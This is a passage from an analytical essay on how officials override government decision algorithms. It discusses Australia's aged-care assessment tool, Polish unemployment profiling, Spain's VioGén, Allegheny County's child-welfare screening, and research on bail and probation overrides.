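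The reasons for the 132 changes would be more informative than the total. The department has blamed assessors for inappropriate results, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. The independent MP Monique Ryan replied that the department had "missed the point". The department's position would have some support if reviewers mostly corrected answers, but the fault would lie in the software if they mostly left the answers alone and found that the Rules had been misapplied.

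### The Ombudsman's report

In April 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, announced an investigation of the IAT. The Australian Human Rights Commission supported the investigation in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) and called for human oversight, transparency and accessible review. On 26 October, Anderson published a 104-page report with ten recommendations.

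The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. As EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) explained, he agreed with the department that the current law gives assessors no authority to replace the algorithm's results, but he objected to the law and to how the department had made it. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports that he said the department had created a legal framework without understanding "key components" of it, and might still not understand them. This is hard to reconcile with the talking points of a year earlier, in which officials assured assessors that the change rested on clear legal guidance.

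Anderson also found that the public could not learn how answers became results, and said the IAT would remain a "technological black box" unless the department became more open. The official who wrote the October 2025 email had said it was "not a black box model", because independent experts could examine it. The two used the term in different senses. Regression equations are simple enough for an expert to follow, but only if the expert can see them. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, less than three weeks before the report came out. Anderson welcomed this, but said it was not yet clear that outsiders could use the information to reproduce a person's result. He also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations on automated decisions from the Royal Commission into Robodebt, an earlier scheme that calculated welfare debts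 incorrectly.

The department had not made sure that assessment organisations met the quality-control terms of their contracts, and had not checked that every assessor had the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which relayed a report in The Guardian. The department had planned to monitor overrides through these contracts.

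The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. Orange City Life reports that Anderson raised serious questions about results, "many of which were inappropriate", but he had no measured rate to support this. His findings about law, consultation and transparency are strong reasons to doubt the system, but they do not show whether the IAT is more or less accurate than the assessors it overrules.

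### The department's case

The department cited the 22,000 trial assessments of 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which it had used to change the funding algorithm. Anderson answered that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. He found that the department's public statements gave the impression that the trials and consultations concerned the current model, when the department had held no meaningful consultation on that model.

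The department's case was weakest on testing. It emerged at a Senate hearing that nobody had trialled the algorithm before the launch, Aged Care Guide reported. The 2023 trial had tested the questions and collected answers for developers to use, but those answers had gaps. Fewer than 3 per cent of participants completed the depression scale or either of two incontinence scales (at most about 660 people for each), probably because few met the criteria for using them. Assessors rarely used the cognitive tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them. The later assessments greatly enlarge the sample, but more answers alone cannot show that the levels produced from them met people's needs.

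Consistency is a better argument for withdrawing the override. If assessors can change levels freely, two people with the same needs may receive amounts that differ by thousands of dollars because one had a more generous assessor. Wealthier or more articulate applicants may also be better at persuading an assessor to help. An algorithm assigns the same level to any two people with identical answers.

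The answers, however, still come from assessors, who may describe the same person differently. Hindustan Times adds that each of the 11 tests in the IAT has its own error rate, and argues that the errors compound when the algorithm combines the tests. The errors could also partly cancel out, so this needs checking. The department removed the easily visible variation in overrides but paid less attention to variation in the assessors' answers, even though it relied on those answers for consistency. Its failure to check the assessors' qualifications and their employers' quality control therefore matters a great deal.

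The department's other argument, that money for aged care is limited, deserves serious consideration. Assessors meet the applicant but not the others waiting for care, so their overrides are likely to raise awards more often than lower them. If overrides moved one in twenty of the 390,000 people with packages up a single level, the cost would be between A$103 million and A$390 million a year. With a fixed budget, that money would have to come from other recipients or from people still waiting.

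But the programme's immediate problem may not have been a shortage of money. According to Head Topics, the MP Rebekha Sharkie told Parliament that the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the previous financial year. Rae blamed providers' limited capacity to deliver services. If capacity remains limited, overrides would strain the supply of workers more than the budget. Anderson replied to the department that assessment results affect people's well-being, independence and living circumstances. That is true, but it applies equally to the people in the queue, so it doesn't settle how generous an override should be.

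His main recommendation was to change the law so that delegates could substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. A reviewer could check the professional judgement required by the first ground, but the second is very broad, since more care is in almost any applicant's interests. A legislature worried about cost could adopt the first and narrow the second, for example to cases where the person would otherwise be unsafe at home. The department only "noted" the recommendation and pointed to its own narrower process for complex cases.

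### Attempts to restore it

Political pressure had grown for months before the report. In February 2026 Ryan asked Rae in Parliament whether the reforms were "robo aged care" (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). Twenty-one federal politicians from different parties later signed an open letter calling for human oversight. The government preferred to change the process around the algorithm and keep its result binding on assessors. In June HelloCare dismissed one such change as "a modest administrative fix" and said advocates, clinicians and families wanted human judgement back.

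In July, according to UA.News, the government announced a procedure for assessors to refer to the department any results they think are wrong. This is better than having no route, because the assessor can start the process and the referral should leave a record of the disagreement. Anderson doubted that it was enough. A referral can change a person's level only if someone who handles it has the power to award a different one, and in 2025 the department read the Rules as giving nobody that power. Without a change to the Rules or the Act, the central team might be able to correct wrong answers in an assessment but not change a result that follows from correct answers.

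In October 2026, according to Head Topics, the government also promised a review route for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027. Press accounts do not make clear whether the route replaces the July procedure or adds to it. If the department's definition of "exceptional" includes a carer who is about to leave, the route could help people like Mrs Doyle. If it covers only a short list of rare conditions, most people with an ordinary disagreement about their level will still have to ask for a review themselves.

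The opposition wants the override itself restored. Its aged-care spokeswoman, Senator Anne Ruston, introduced the Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill 2026. According to the Change.org petition, the Senate has passed such a bill and the government is blocking it in the House of Representatives, but a campaign page is weak evidence of a bill's progress.

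A Senate committee has since taken a similar position. The Senate Standing Committees on Community Affairs' *Support at Home Program* inquiry covers assessment, prices, hardship assistance and the effects on First Nations and culturally diverse communities. Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026) reported on 26 November that the committee, whose interim report made 19 recommendations, wanted clinicians to be able to override the algorithms. According to Head Topics, the committee asked for an immediate change in the law to allow this at the point of assessment, which would spare applicants a later review. It also wanted the department to review recipients' contributions, which range from 5 to 80 per cent of the cost of services.

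The committee's chair, Greens senator Penny Allman-Payne, accused the government of systematically rationing care. Ruston said the committee had endorsed the Coalition's view that an algorithm should never have the final say. Labor senators reserved their position until the final report, which the committee has postponed to November 2027.

The government has promised to hold an independent review before then of how the IAT sets funding levels and priority categories. It expects to publish the report and table it in Parliament in the first half of 2027.

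## How often officers depart from the algorithm

Managers may be tempted to read a low override rate as a sign that the algorithm works. But the share of flags that officers overturn depends on how many flags are wrong as well as on what officers do with them:

*r* = *ec* + (1 − *e*)*m*

Here *r* is the override rate, *e* is the share of flags that are wrong, *c* is the share of wrong flags that officers overturn, and *m* is the share of right flags that they overturn. The agency can calculate *r* from its files, but it has to investigate individual cases to learn the other three. Suppose that at each of three agencies, officers see 1,000 yes-or-no flags and overturn ten.

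| Agency | Wrong flags | Wrong flags overturned | Right flags overturned | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 200 | 10 | 0 | 190 |
| C | 50 | 0 | 10 | 60 |

All three agencies would report an override rate of 1 per cent. Agency A has an accurate algorithm and careful officers. Agency B's officers miss nearly every error, perhaps because they rarely check. Agency C would have done better without any overrides.

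The choice of denominator can also change the rate. If an algorithm processes 10,000 cases but officers see only 1,000 of them and overturn 50, the rate is 5 per cent of the cases they saw and 0.5 per cent of all cases. An average can hide large differences between officers. A rate of 1 per cent could mean that every officer overrides occasionally, or that nine officers in ten never do and the tenth overturns one flag in ten.

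### Poland's three profiles

In 2014 the Polish government introduced an algorithm that determined what help unemployed people could apply for. Job centres in almost 350 towns and cities used it. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the algorithm used 24 pieces of information about each person. Clerks collected eight at registration, including age, gender, disability and time out of work, and most of the others in an interview. The clerk had to match each interview answer to a list, although the questions sounded open. The question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 possible answers.

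The answers were scored, and the total score put each person in one of three profiles. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) reported that 2 per cent of unemployed people were in Profile I, for those likely to find work with little help. Another 65 per cent were in Profile II, which gave access to the widest range of support. The other 33 per cent were in Profile III, for people with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction. In theory, they could apply for some kinds of help, but job centres had little to offer them.

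The software let clerks accept or refuse the profile. Early statistics cited by AlgorithmWatch indicate that they overrode it in just under 1% of cases. The article doesn't give the period or the number of decisions, so it doesn't show whether clerks became more or less willing to disagree as they got used to the tool. Its author, Jędrzej Niklas, had earlier co-written a report on the scheme for Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital-rights organisation. That report, published in October 2015, used statistics from 100 labour offices and interviews with officials and unemployed people.

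Many job centres were dissatisfied with the algorithm despite the low override rate. In the government's own evaluation, 44 per cent said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. An office could think a profile was accurate but have no use for it because it had no training places to offer. Even so, dissatisfaction was so widespread that it is hard to assume officers agreed with the profile in all of the 99 cases in 100 where they accepted it.

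Clerks could also disagree with the algorithm without overriding it. HIIG describes some who treated the computer as the final decision-maker, some who used the profile as one part of a broader assessment, and some who adjusted it to what the unemployed person expected. If a clerk chose different interview answers to reach the expected profile, the statistics would have counted this input adjustment as an acceptance. In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) drew on interviews, documents and statistics and also found that clerks worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it. Clerks therefore probably departed from the algorithm in more than 1 per cent of cases, but the override statistics cannot show how many more.

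The labour ministry wanted clerks to have the final say, but it also wanted job centres to make decisions in a more standard way. These aims conflicted, because each override replaced the standard result with a clerk's own judgement. The ministry had no direct authority over the centres, which belonged to local government, so software was one of its few ways to influence them.

Some of the profiles that clerks accepted may have been legally wrong. In a 2025 article, Mazur and a co-author compared the algorithm with the legislation behind it, found discrepancies far beyond what turning law into code requires, and attributed them to political decisions. A clerk who looked only for mistakes in one person's answers would not have noticed such an error.

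Unemployed people in Poland had no right to challenge their profile or have a human reconsider it. The Supreme Audit Office found that the profiling system was ineffective and could lead to discrimination. The scoring rules treated women differently from men, and single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed in Profile III. The Human Rights Commissioner took the scheme to the Constitutional Tribunal, mainly arguing that parliament, not the government, should have specified which data the tool could use. The Tribunal agreed in 2018, and the government decided to abolish profiling by December 2019. The ruling concerned who could write the rules, so it did not settle whether review by clerks had protected anyone.

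### Spain's VioGén

VioGén is a Spanish Interior Ministry system that police use to decide how much protection to give women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer answers questions about the case, and the algorithm gives a risk level that determines the protective measures. The officer may raise the level but not lower it. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (Eticas Foundation, 2022) reported that officers kept the algorithm's level in about 95 per cent of cases.

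Spain's override rate of about 5 per cent is higher than Poland's, but that does not mean Spanish police were more independent than Polish clerks. The Spanish rate includes only increases, so it leaves out cases where an officer thought the level was too high. Accepting a wrong flag in Poland might deprive someone of a training course, but in Spain it might leave a woman without protection from a violent man. Spanish officers therefore had a strong reason to raise a doubtful level. They seldom did, which could mean that the levels were usually right or that officers trusted them too much.

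It is hard to tell from later events whether an officer was right to raise a woman's risk level. If nobody attacks her, the extra protection may have worked or may never have been necessary. Cases in which officers left a low level unchanged are more informative, because those women received little protection that could have changed the outcome.

### Why officers accept flags

Most research on why people follow algorithms too readily has looked at the limits of human judgement. In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argued that this research neglects the conditions officers work in, and used the Polish scheme to identify factors related to policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The remedy depends on the cause, since teaching officers to notice wrong flags won't help those who already notice them but are afraid to say so.

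*Automation bias* affects officers who sincerely believe the algorithm. Green distinguishes errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, from errors of commission, where a person follows the system's advice despite contrary evidence. He cites a study in which London police using live facial recognition judged the computer's matches correct at three times the true rate. Automation can also weaken the skills people need to check it, so an officer who once set care hours without help may become worse at noticing when the hours are wrong.

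According to AlgorithmWatch, Polish clerks seldom overrode profiles, mainly because they lacked time. Accepting a flag may take one click, while overriding it can mean finding documents, writing an explanation and waiting for a supervisor. Agencies often buy algorithms to save staff time, and if an agency has already cut its staff to match the expected saving, its officers have no spare time for overrides.

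*Fear of blame* also discouraged the Polish clerks from overriding the computer's profiles, because they worried about what their supervisors would do if someone later questioned a decision. A clerk who accepted a bad profile could point to the computer, but had no such defence after overriding a good one. In some jobs, fear of blame can encourage overrides instead. Green cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial and detained them. A judge may appear in the newspapers if a released defendant commits a crime, but hardly anyone will hear about a detained defendant who would have caused no trouble. If judges think this way, fear of blame leads them to override more often, mostly to detain defendants.

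A wrong flag is harder to recognise when people don't know how it arose. The Polish government kept the scoring rules confidential until a court judgment, so unemployed people could not tell a clerk which answer had put them in the wrong profile. Once the rules were public, some people used them to manipulate the result.

More information does not always help the person checking the flag. Green cites studies in which explanations led people to trust an algorithm's advice even when it was wrong, and another in which people who could see how a model worked were worse at detecting its errors. These studies concerned predictions, whereas Mrs Doyle's flag was based on rules. A short list of the answers that led to Level 2 would have shown her officer that the result depended on her daughter's help, which the officer knew was about to end.

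Managers' targets can change how officers respond to an algorithm even when it makes no recommendation they could override. In *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, Arni and Körtner (2026) studied an experiment at public employment offices in the Swiss canton of Fribourg. Switzerland judges such offices by how quickly people find work, how many become long-term unemployed, how many use up their benefits and how many register again. A survey found that 23 per cent of caseworkers had written targets linked to these measures, and that supervisors discussed the measures with another 57 per cent without setting formal targets.

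The algorithm in Fribourg predicted how long each new job seeker would be out of work. The experiment covered 86 caseworkers and 3,183 job seekers, with data from October 2013 to February 2014. After the first meeting, caseworkers gave their own estimate, and the software then showed them the algorithm's prediction in a randomly chosen half of the cases. The canton hoped caseworkers would give more help to people at risk of long-term unemployment.

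Caseworkers learned from the predictions, but they put more effort into people who were already likely to find work soon. They were more likely to arrange a second meeting within a month for job seekers who were predicted to have a short spell of unemployment. These job seekers left unemployment faster than similar people whose caseworkers had not seen the prediction, and their later wages were no different. The effect was largest when the caseworker had also expected a short spell.

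Arni and Körtner think the caseworkers were avoiding blame. A search longer than three months looks like the caseworker's fault if a supervisor can see that the prediction was three months, but like bad luck if the prediction was a year. The pattern fits this account, but the experiment varied only whether caseworkers saw the prediction, not how supervisors judged them, so the explanation is less certain than the shift in effort. No override rate could have revealed that shift, because a prediction of 90 days includes no recommendation about how often to meet someone.

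### Testing automation bias and stereotypes

Administrative records rarely show why an officer accepted a flag. Researchers can get closer to an answer by inventing a case, randomly varying the advice people receive about it and comparing their decisions. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) used this method in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* to test for automation bias and for *selective adherence*, which means following advice when it matches a stereotype about the group of the person being assessed and ignoring it when it doesn't.

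The three experiments took place in the Netherlands and concerned imaginary decisions about teachers' contracts. In the first, 605 people received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, so there was no evidence of automation bias. The second experiment, with 904 people, had the same result. Its participants also showed selective adherence, following advice more often when it fitted a group stereotype. The effect was similar whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert.

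The third experiment used 1,345 civil servants, who are more like the officers who handle real flags. It again found no automation bias, and this time no selective adherence either. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but civil servants may also differ from the public in other ways, and the experiment had no pre-scandal group of civil servants for comparison.

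The null results on automation bias show only that people did not defer to an algorithm more than to a human expert who gave the same advice. People could still have deferred too much to both. An agency that replaced its algorithm with a panel of experts might therefore find its officers just as reluctant to disagree. The experiments also left out two of the main causes of acceptance in Poland, queues of waiting applicants and fear of supervisors.

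*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul et al., 2025), a later experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether human reviewers correct an algorithm that discriminates. In the experiment, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some worked with a generic system that discriminated, and others with one programmed to be fair.

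Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one. Human oversight therefore did not prevent the discrimination, and an employer who compared only the override rates would not have detected it. Decisions made with the fair system showed less gender bias, but participants' own biases still influenced them. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The study concluded that reviewers needed guidance on when to override.

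The participants were private-sector professionals making simulated decisions, so the result may not fully apply to benefit officers, who often have legal duties to treat people equally. But it suggests a limit that would apply to officers too. An officer who sees one applicant at a time may have no way of knowing that the algorithm scores women lower than similar men, because each recommendation can look reasonable on its own.

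### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green collected 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by automated means, fourteen stress that the human keeps discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". He argues that all three approaches require oversight that people cannot provide, and that they make bad algorithms look safe.

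Green cites many experiments and field studies showing that people struggle to judge whether an algorithm's prediction is accurate, so they reject good advice and accept bad advice. Algorithmic advice can make their predictions more accurate on average, but they are usually wrong about when to depart from it. Judges who departed from risk scores were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. There are exceptions, such as the child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of their algorithm's errors in one study.

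The second flaw is that officials can use the promise of oversight to deflect criticism of an algorithm. Green gives the example of Austria's employment agency, which praised its algorithm as objective and precise but called it only a "second opinion" when critics objected. Officials can also blame the person who followed the algorithm. When Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a false facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The detective may have been careless, but senior officials had chosen to give detectives a tool that, by the chief's own admission, was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

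Green also objects to using the override rate to show that oversight is real. Under some European and British guidance, a regulator should treat decisions as solely automated if humans agree with the algorithm too often. An agency with a very accurate algorithm could then have its decisions treated as solely automated because its officers rightly accepted nearly every flag. In Agency A, where ten of 1,000 flags were wrong, officers who had to reach an override rate of 5 per cent would need to overturn at least 40 correct flags. Green thinks that if an algorithm needs many overrides before anyone can trust it, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

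Most of Green's evidence concerns statistical predictions, and the first part of his case is strongest for them. Like Meehl's finding, it has little bearing on officers who correct factual errors. Green's remedy is to add missing considerations to the algorithm, but designers cannot list every rare fact that might matter.

The claim that oversight legitimises bad tools is plausible but harder to prove. Green shows that officials and courts point to human discretion when they defend algorithms, but not that they would have abandoned the algorithms without that argument. In Poland, auditors, campaigners and the Human Rights Commissioner attacked the scheme despite the ministry's promise that clerks would have the final say, but it still ran for about five years.

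### Whether training, time and design can help

A natural reply to Green is that agencies have usually asked people to oversee algorithms under bad conditions, and that better conditions would improve oversight. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban take roughly this view. They want agencies to give reviewers training, enough time, useful software and support for overturning decisions. They admit that nobody yet knows what the training should contain, and advise agencies to monitor whether it works.

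Green accepts that some improvement is likely and calls its extent an open empirical question. He cites evidence that training can reduce automation bias but does not remove it. He also thinks the task is badly conceived. Agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than people, then ask those same people to catch the algorithms' mistakes, even though judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one.

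The design of the software looks more promising. In some experiments, people made better use of an algorithm when they had to record a preliminary decision before seeing its advice. Mrs Doyle's officer could have entered "Level 3" before the software showed "Level 2", and would then have had to abandon a considered opinion to accept the recommendation. The agency would also have had a record of the disagreement, even if the officer gave in. Green thinks researchers should also test requiring officers to justify their overrides in writing.

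The Fribourg experiment included such a step, since caseworkers recorded their own estimates before seeing the algorithm's. They learned from the predictions but still directed their effort to the wrong people, and better software would not have changed how supervisors judged the caseworkers. Because every caseworker gave an estimate first, the experiment cannot show whether doing so helped. It does show that officers can understand an algorithm's output and still use it in a way their agency did not intend.

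The reply is weakest on the question of time. Clerks in Poland said they had too little of it, but interviews and statistics from a single national scheme cannot show how many more wrong profiles they would have caught with another ten minutes per person. An agency could find out by giving randomly chosen officers smaller caseloads and having independent reviewers check a sample of their decisions. But an agency that adopted an algorithm to save money may not want to pay for the extra time.

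Green would require agencies to run tests before adopting an algorithm for high-stakes decisions. They would first decide whether an algorithm suited the decision. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, he would rely mostly on the algorithm. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, he would have humans decide alone. In mixed cases, he would have humans decide by default and add the algorithm only if research showed that it improved their decisions.

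Under Green's proposal, an agency that wanted officers to work with an algorithm would then have to show that they could, first through laboratory studies of ordinary people and later through studies of its own staff. It would publish the results and seek approval from the public or an elected body. After adopting the algorithm, it would track overrides for signs of racial disparity. This process would be slow and expensive for a small agency with a simple eligibility rule, though Green intends it only for high-stakes uses. In Poland, a trial in a few job centres could have shown before the national launch that clerks lacked the time to question the profiles.

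## Whether overrides correct errors or add them

An override can correct an error or add one. To find out which, an agency would have to compare what happened after the override with what would have happened without it, but the agency can observe only the first.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Suppose an algorithm recommends refusing 1,000 applications for home care, and officers overturn 50 of the refusals. The agency later finds that 40 of those 50 people needed the care. To judge whether the officers chose well, it also needs to know how many of the other 950 people needed it. If 760 did, the officers did no better than picking 50 people at random, but if only 95 did, they chose very well. The agency cannot tell which is true because it stopped following people once it had refused them.

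Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) called this difficulty *The Selective Labels Problem*. A *label* is the recorded outcome that shows whether a past decision was right, and the decision itself determines which cases get one. A court can see whether a released defendant turns up for trial, but not whether a detained defendant would have. Similarly, Mrs Doyle's agency can see how she manages on six hours of care, but not how she would have managed on ten.

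The problem is milder for rules-based flags, which a reviewer can check against the facts and the law without waiting for an outcome. Predictions are harder to check, and so are judgements about who would benefit from a service.

Researchers can get around this problem if an agency assigns cases to officials more or less at random. Suppose two judges each receive 100 similar defendants. The stricter judge releases 60, and six of them miss their court date. The more lenient judge releases 80, and 16 miss it. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would have released, the extra 20 people account for ten of the missed dates, so about half of the defendants the judges disagree about would miss court if released. The calculation is not valid if the judges disagree about whom to release as well as how many.

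Researchers can also vary what officers see, as the Fribourg experiment did, or use a fault that gave officers wrong scores. Some use outcomes that another organisation records for everyone, such as hospital admissions. An agency can order a blind re-review of its own cases, but this shows whether two people agree, not how the applicant fared.

### A fault in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. A call screener decides whether to *screen in* a report, which sends an investigator to the family's home. State law requires an investigation of some serious allegations, but screeners have discretion over the rest, which mostly concern neglect.

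In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives screeners a score from 1 to 20 based on county records of matters such as earlier reports, court cases and time in jail. The original version estimated each child's chance of entering foster care and of being reported again, and showed the highest score for any child in the family. If a child's foster-care score was 18 or more, the software labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in", but a screener could override this flag and screen the report out with a supervisor's approval.

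Some of the scores were later found to be wrong, often because the software had read a family's history as zero. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that screeners saw with the scores the tool should have shown, using 11,802 reports from before and after the launch, dated January 2015 to December 2017. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some errors were large enough to add or remove the mandatory label.

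Screeners overrode 34 per cent of all mandatory labels and 43 per cent of those the software had applied by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the others. Reports that should have had the mandatory label went to investigation at roughly the same rate whatever score the screener saw, even when the foster-care score was more than 12 points too low.

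Screeners seem to have taken the tool into account, although they would have produced some of the same results if they had ignored it altogether. The share of reports they screened in stayed at about 45 per cent after the launch, while the share for reports that merited the mandatory label rose from 58 to 71 per cent.

The investigators did not see the scores, so they provided a partial check on the screeners' judgement. Among screened-in reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, more than half of those whose displayed score was too low led to services for the family, compared with 15 per cent of the others. The selective labels problem still remains, because no investigator visited the families whose reports the screeners had rejected.

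The study shows that screeners can notice faulty inputs, but not that their judgement is better than a properly working tool's, because it treats the tool's recalculated score as correct. The fault was also unusually easy to catch, because screeners could read the history that the software had missed in the county's database, and they had learned to do so before the tool existed. Even so, 57 per cent of the mistaken mandatory labels led to an investigation, although some of those families may have needed one for reasons outside the score.

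Newer staff may be less likely to catch such a fault. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of child-abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced screeners followed the scores more closely than senior colleagues who had made decisions without them. The newcomers may have trusted the tool too much, or the veterans too little. Senior screeners were also far more likely than newer ones to screen in a report with the same score and similar characteristics, so experience changed their general caution as well as their use of the tool.

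### Race and the Allegheny scores

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the decisions of Allegheny's screeners with those of a hypothetical rule that would replace them and investigate every child the tool rated as high-risk. Shortly before publication, the county told the researchers that its own analysis used different data and exclusions. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the work with the county's data, which reduced the number of children from 51,750 to 35,697.

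| Who decides | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The gap for the tool alone depends on the cut-off. The hypothetical rule would have screened in 58 per cent of all children, more than the screeners did. But a stricter rule that screened in only children with the mandatory label would still have produced a gap of 11.7 points, so the cut-off does not explain the whole difference.

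A smaller racial gap does not prove that decisions were more accurate, and the evidence on accuracy is much weaker. In the original analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0 per cent of children and the screeners for 46.5 per cent. With the county's data, the tool was right for 48.4 per cent and the screeners for 50.4 per cent. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate.

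They also doubted that the comparison was fair, because it measured how well screeners predicted events that the screeners did not consider the point of the decision. In a blog post about the research, GroupLens (2022), a research group, described a screener who looked at criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents abused drugs. The screener said that a ten-year-old prison sentence "has nothing to do with what's going on today". Reading records this way may predict foster care poorly but still be a good way to decide whether a child is in danger this week.

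A later evaluation, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026), compared the county's real decisions before and after the launch, using 79,725 reports, mostly of neglect, made between 2010 and 2019. Before the tool, screeners were 10.9 percentage points more likely to screen in a report involving a Black child than one involving only white children. The tool reduced the gap by 3.3 points. Among the highest-scoring reports, the reduction was 6.0 points, or about two-thirds of the earlier gap.

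Screeners usually needed a supervisor's approval to reject these high-scoring reports, so this restriction on overrides probably contributed to the result. A year-by-year comparison suggests that the gap across all reports later widened again, but the reduction among high-scoring reports lasted.

Rittenhouse and colleagues also estimated how often screeners made mistakes, counting a rejected report as a mistake if a child from the family entered foster care within six months. Such mistakes fell from 1.50 to 1.17 per cent of reports involving white children, and from 3.02 to 2.70 per cent of those involving Black children. Investigations that substantiated no allegation also became less common for both groups. These measures are rough, because a rejected family may avoid foster care only because nobody reports it again, and an investigation may help a family without substantiating anything.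 Rittenhouse's co-authors Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan had helped to develop the tool.

Cheng and colleagues credit the screeners with reducing the tool's racial disparity, while Rittenhouse and colleagues credit the tool with reducing the screeners' disparity. Both could be right, though they appear to disagree. Before the launch, screeners seem to have rejected many high-scoring reports about white children that the new default later sent to investigation. They also continued to reject many high-scoring reports about Black children that a fully automatic rule would have accepted. However, both studies compare whole decision-making systems, and neither follows the families whose flags screeners overrode to find out whether those overrides were right.

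*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment by Grimon and Mills, has a stronger design for measuring the effect of a risk score because it randomly gave child-protection workers access to one. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that access reduced the number of children who went to hospital with injuries. Hospitals record injuries whether or not anyone has investigated the family, so this outcome largely avoids the selective labels problem. *Better Together?* also reports that access reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children, but only 4 per cent of the children involved with the agency were Black, so that result is less certain to hold elsewhere. The workers saw a score without a default recommendation, so the experiment supports showing them information but cannot measure how good their overrides were.

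### Judges who overrule bail recommendations

The best-known evidence that overrides add errors comes from American bail hearings. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, used the near-random assignment of defendants to judges to estimate the missing outcomes, meaning how defendants would have behaved if judges had decided differently. They could then compare each judge's overrides with the algorithm's recommendations.

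About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of them chose no better than chance. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. The evidence on why the two groups differed is only suggestive, but the better judges seem to have used relevant information that the algorithm lacked, while the weaker ones seem to have overreacted to striking events.

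This spread between judges matters as much as the poor average. If an agency abolished overrides because most officers used them badly, it would also lose the corrections made by the few who used them well. Allowing only those few to override would be attractive, but they are hard to identify because a good record can be luck. An officer who decided 20 overrides by tossing a coin would have about a one in four chance of getting at least 12 right.

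Other studies suggest that judges depart from recommendations unevenly. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe research on bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. They also describe a study of sentencing in Maryland, where human error sometimes produced the wrong recommendation. Judges there tended to discount mistakenly harsh recommendations but follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences.

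### Overrides of risk ratings in corrections

Prison and probation agencies use risk ratings to decide how closely to supervise people. Researchers can test whether the original rating or the rating after an override better separates people who later reoffended from those who did not. Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2012) found that professional overrides made the ratings less accurate in Ontario. Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten (2016), in *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision*, found the same for American federal probation, where officers almost always used overrides to raise the risk level.

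These findings suggest that professional experience does not reliably improve a risk rating. But they overstate the harm if the overrides had another purpose. Federal probation's policy overrides, for example, guard against rare and serious crimes, so they will make the ratings worse at predicting reoffending in general, even if every officer applies them perfectly.

Closer supervision, like police protection in VioGén, may prevent an offence and so make a justified increase look unnecessary. It may also uncover offences that would otherwise go unnoticed, which can make an increase look justified when it wasn't needed. The comparison is therefore better evidence of whether overrides improve a forecast than of whether they lead to better supervision.

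### From courts to care and housing

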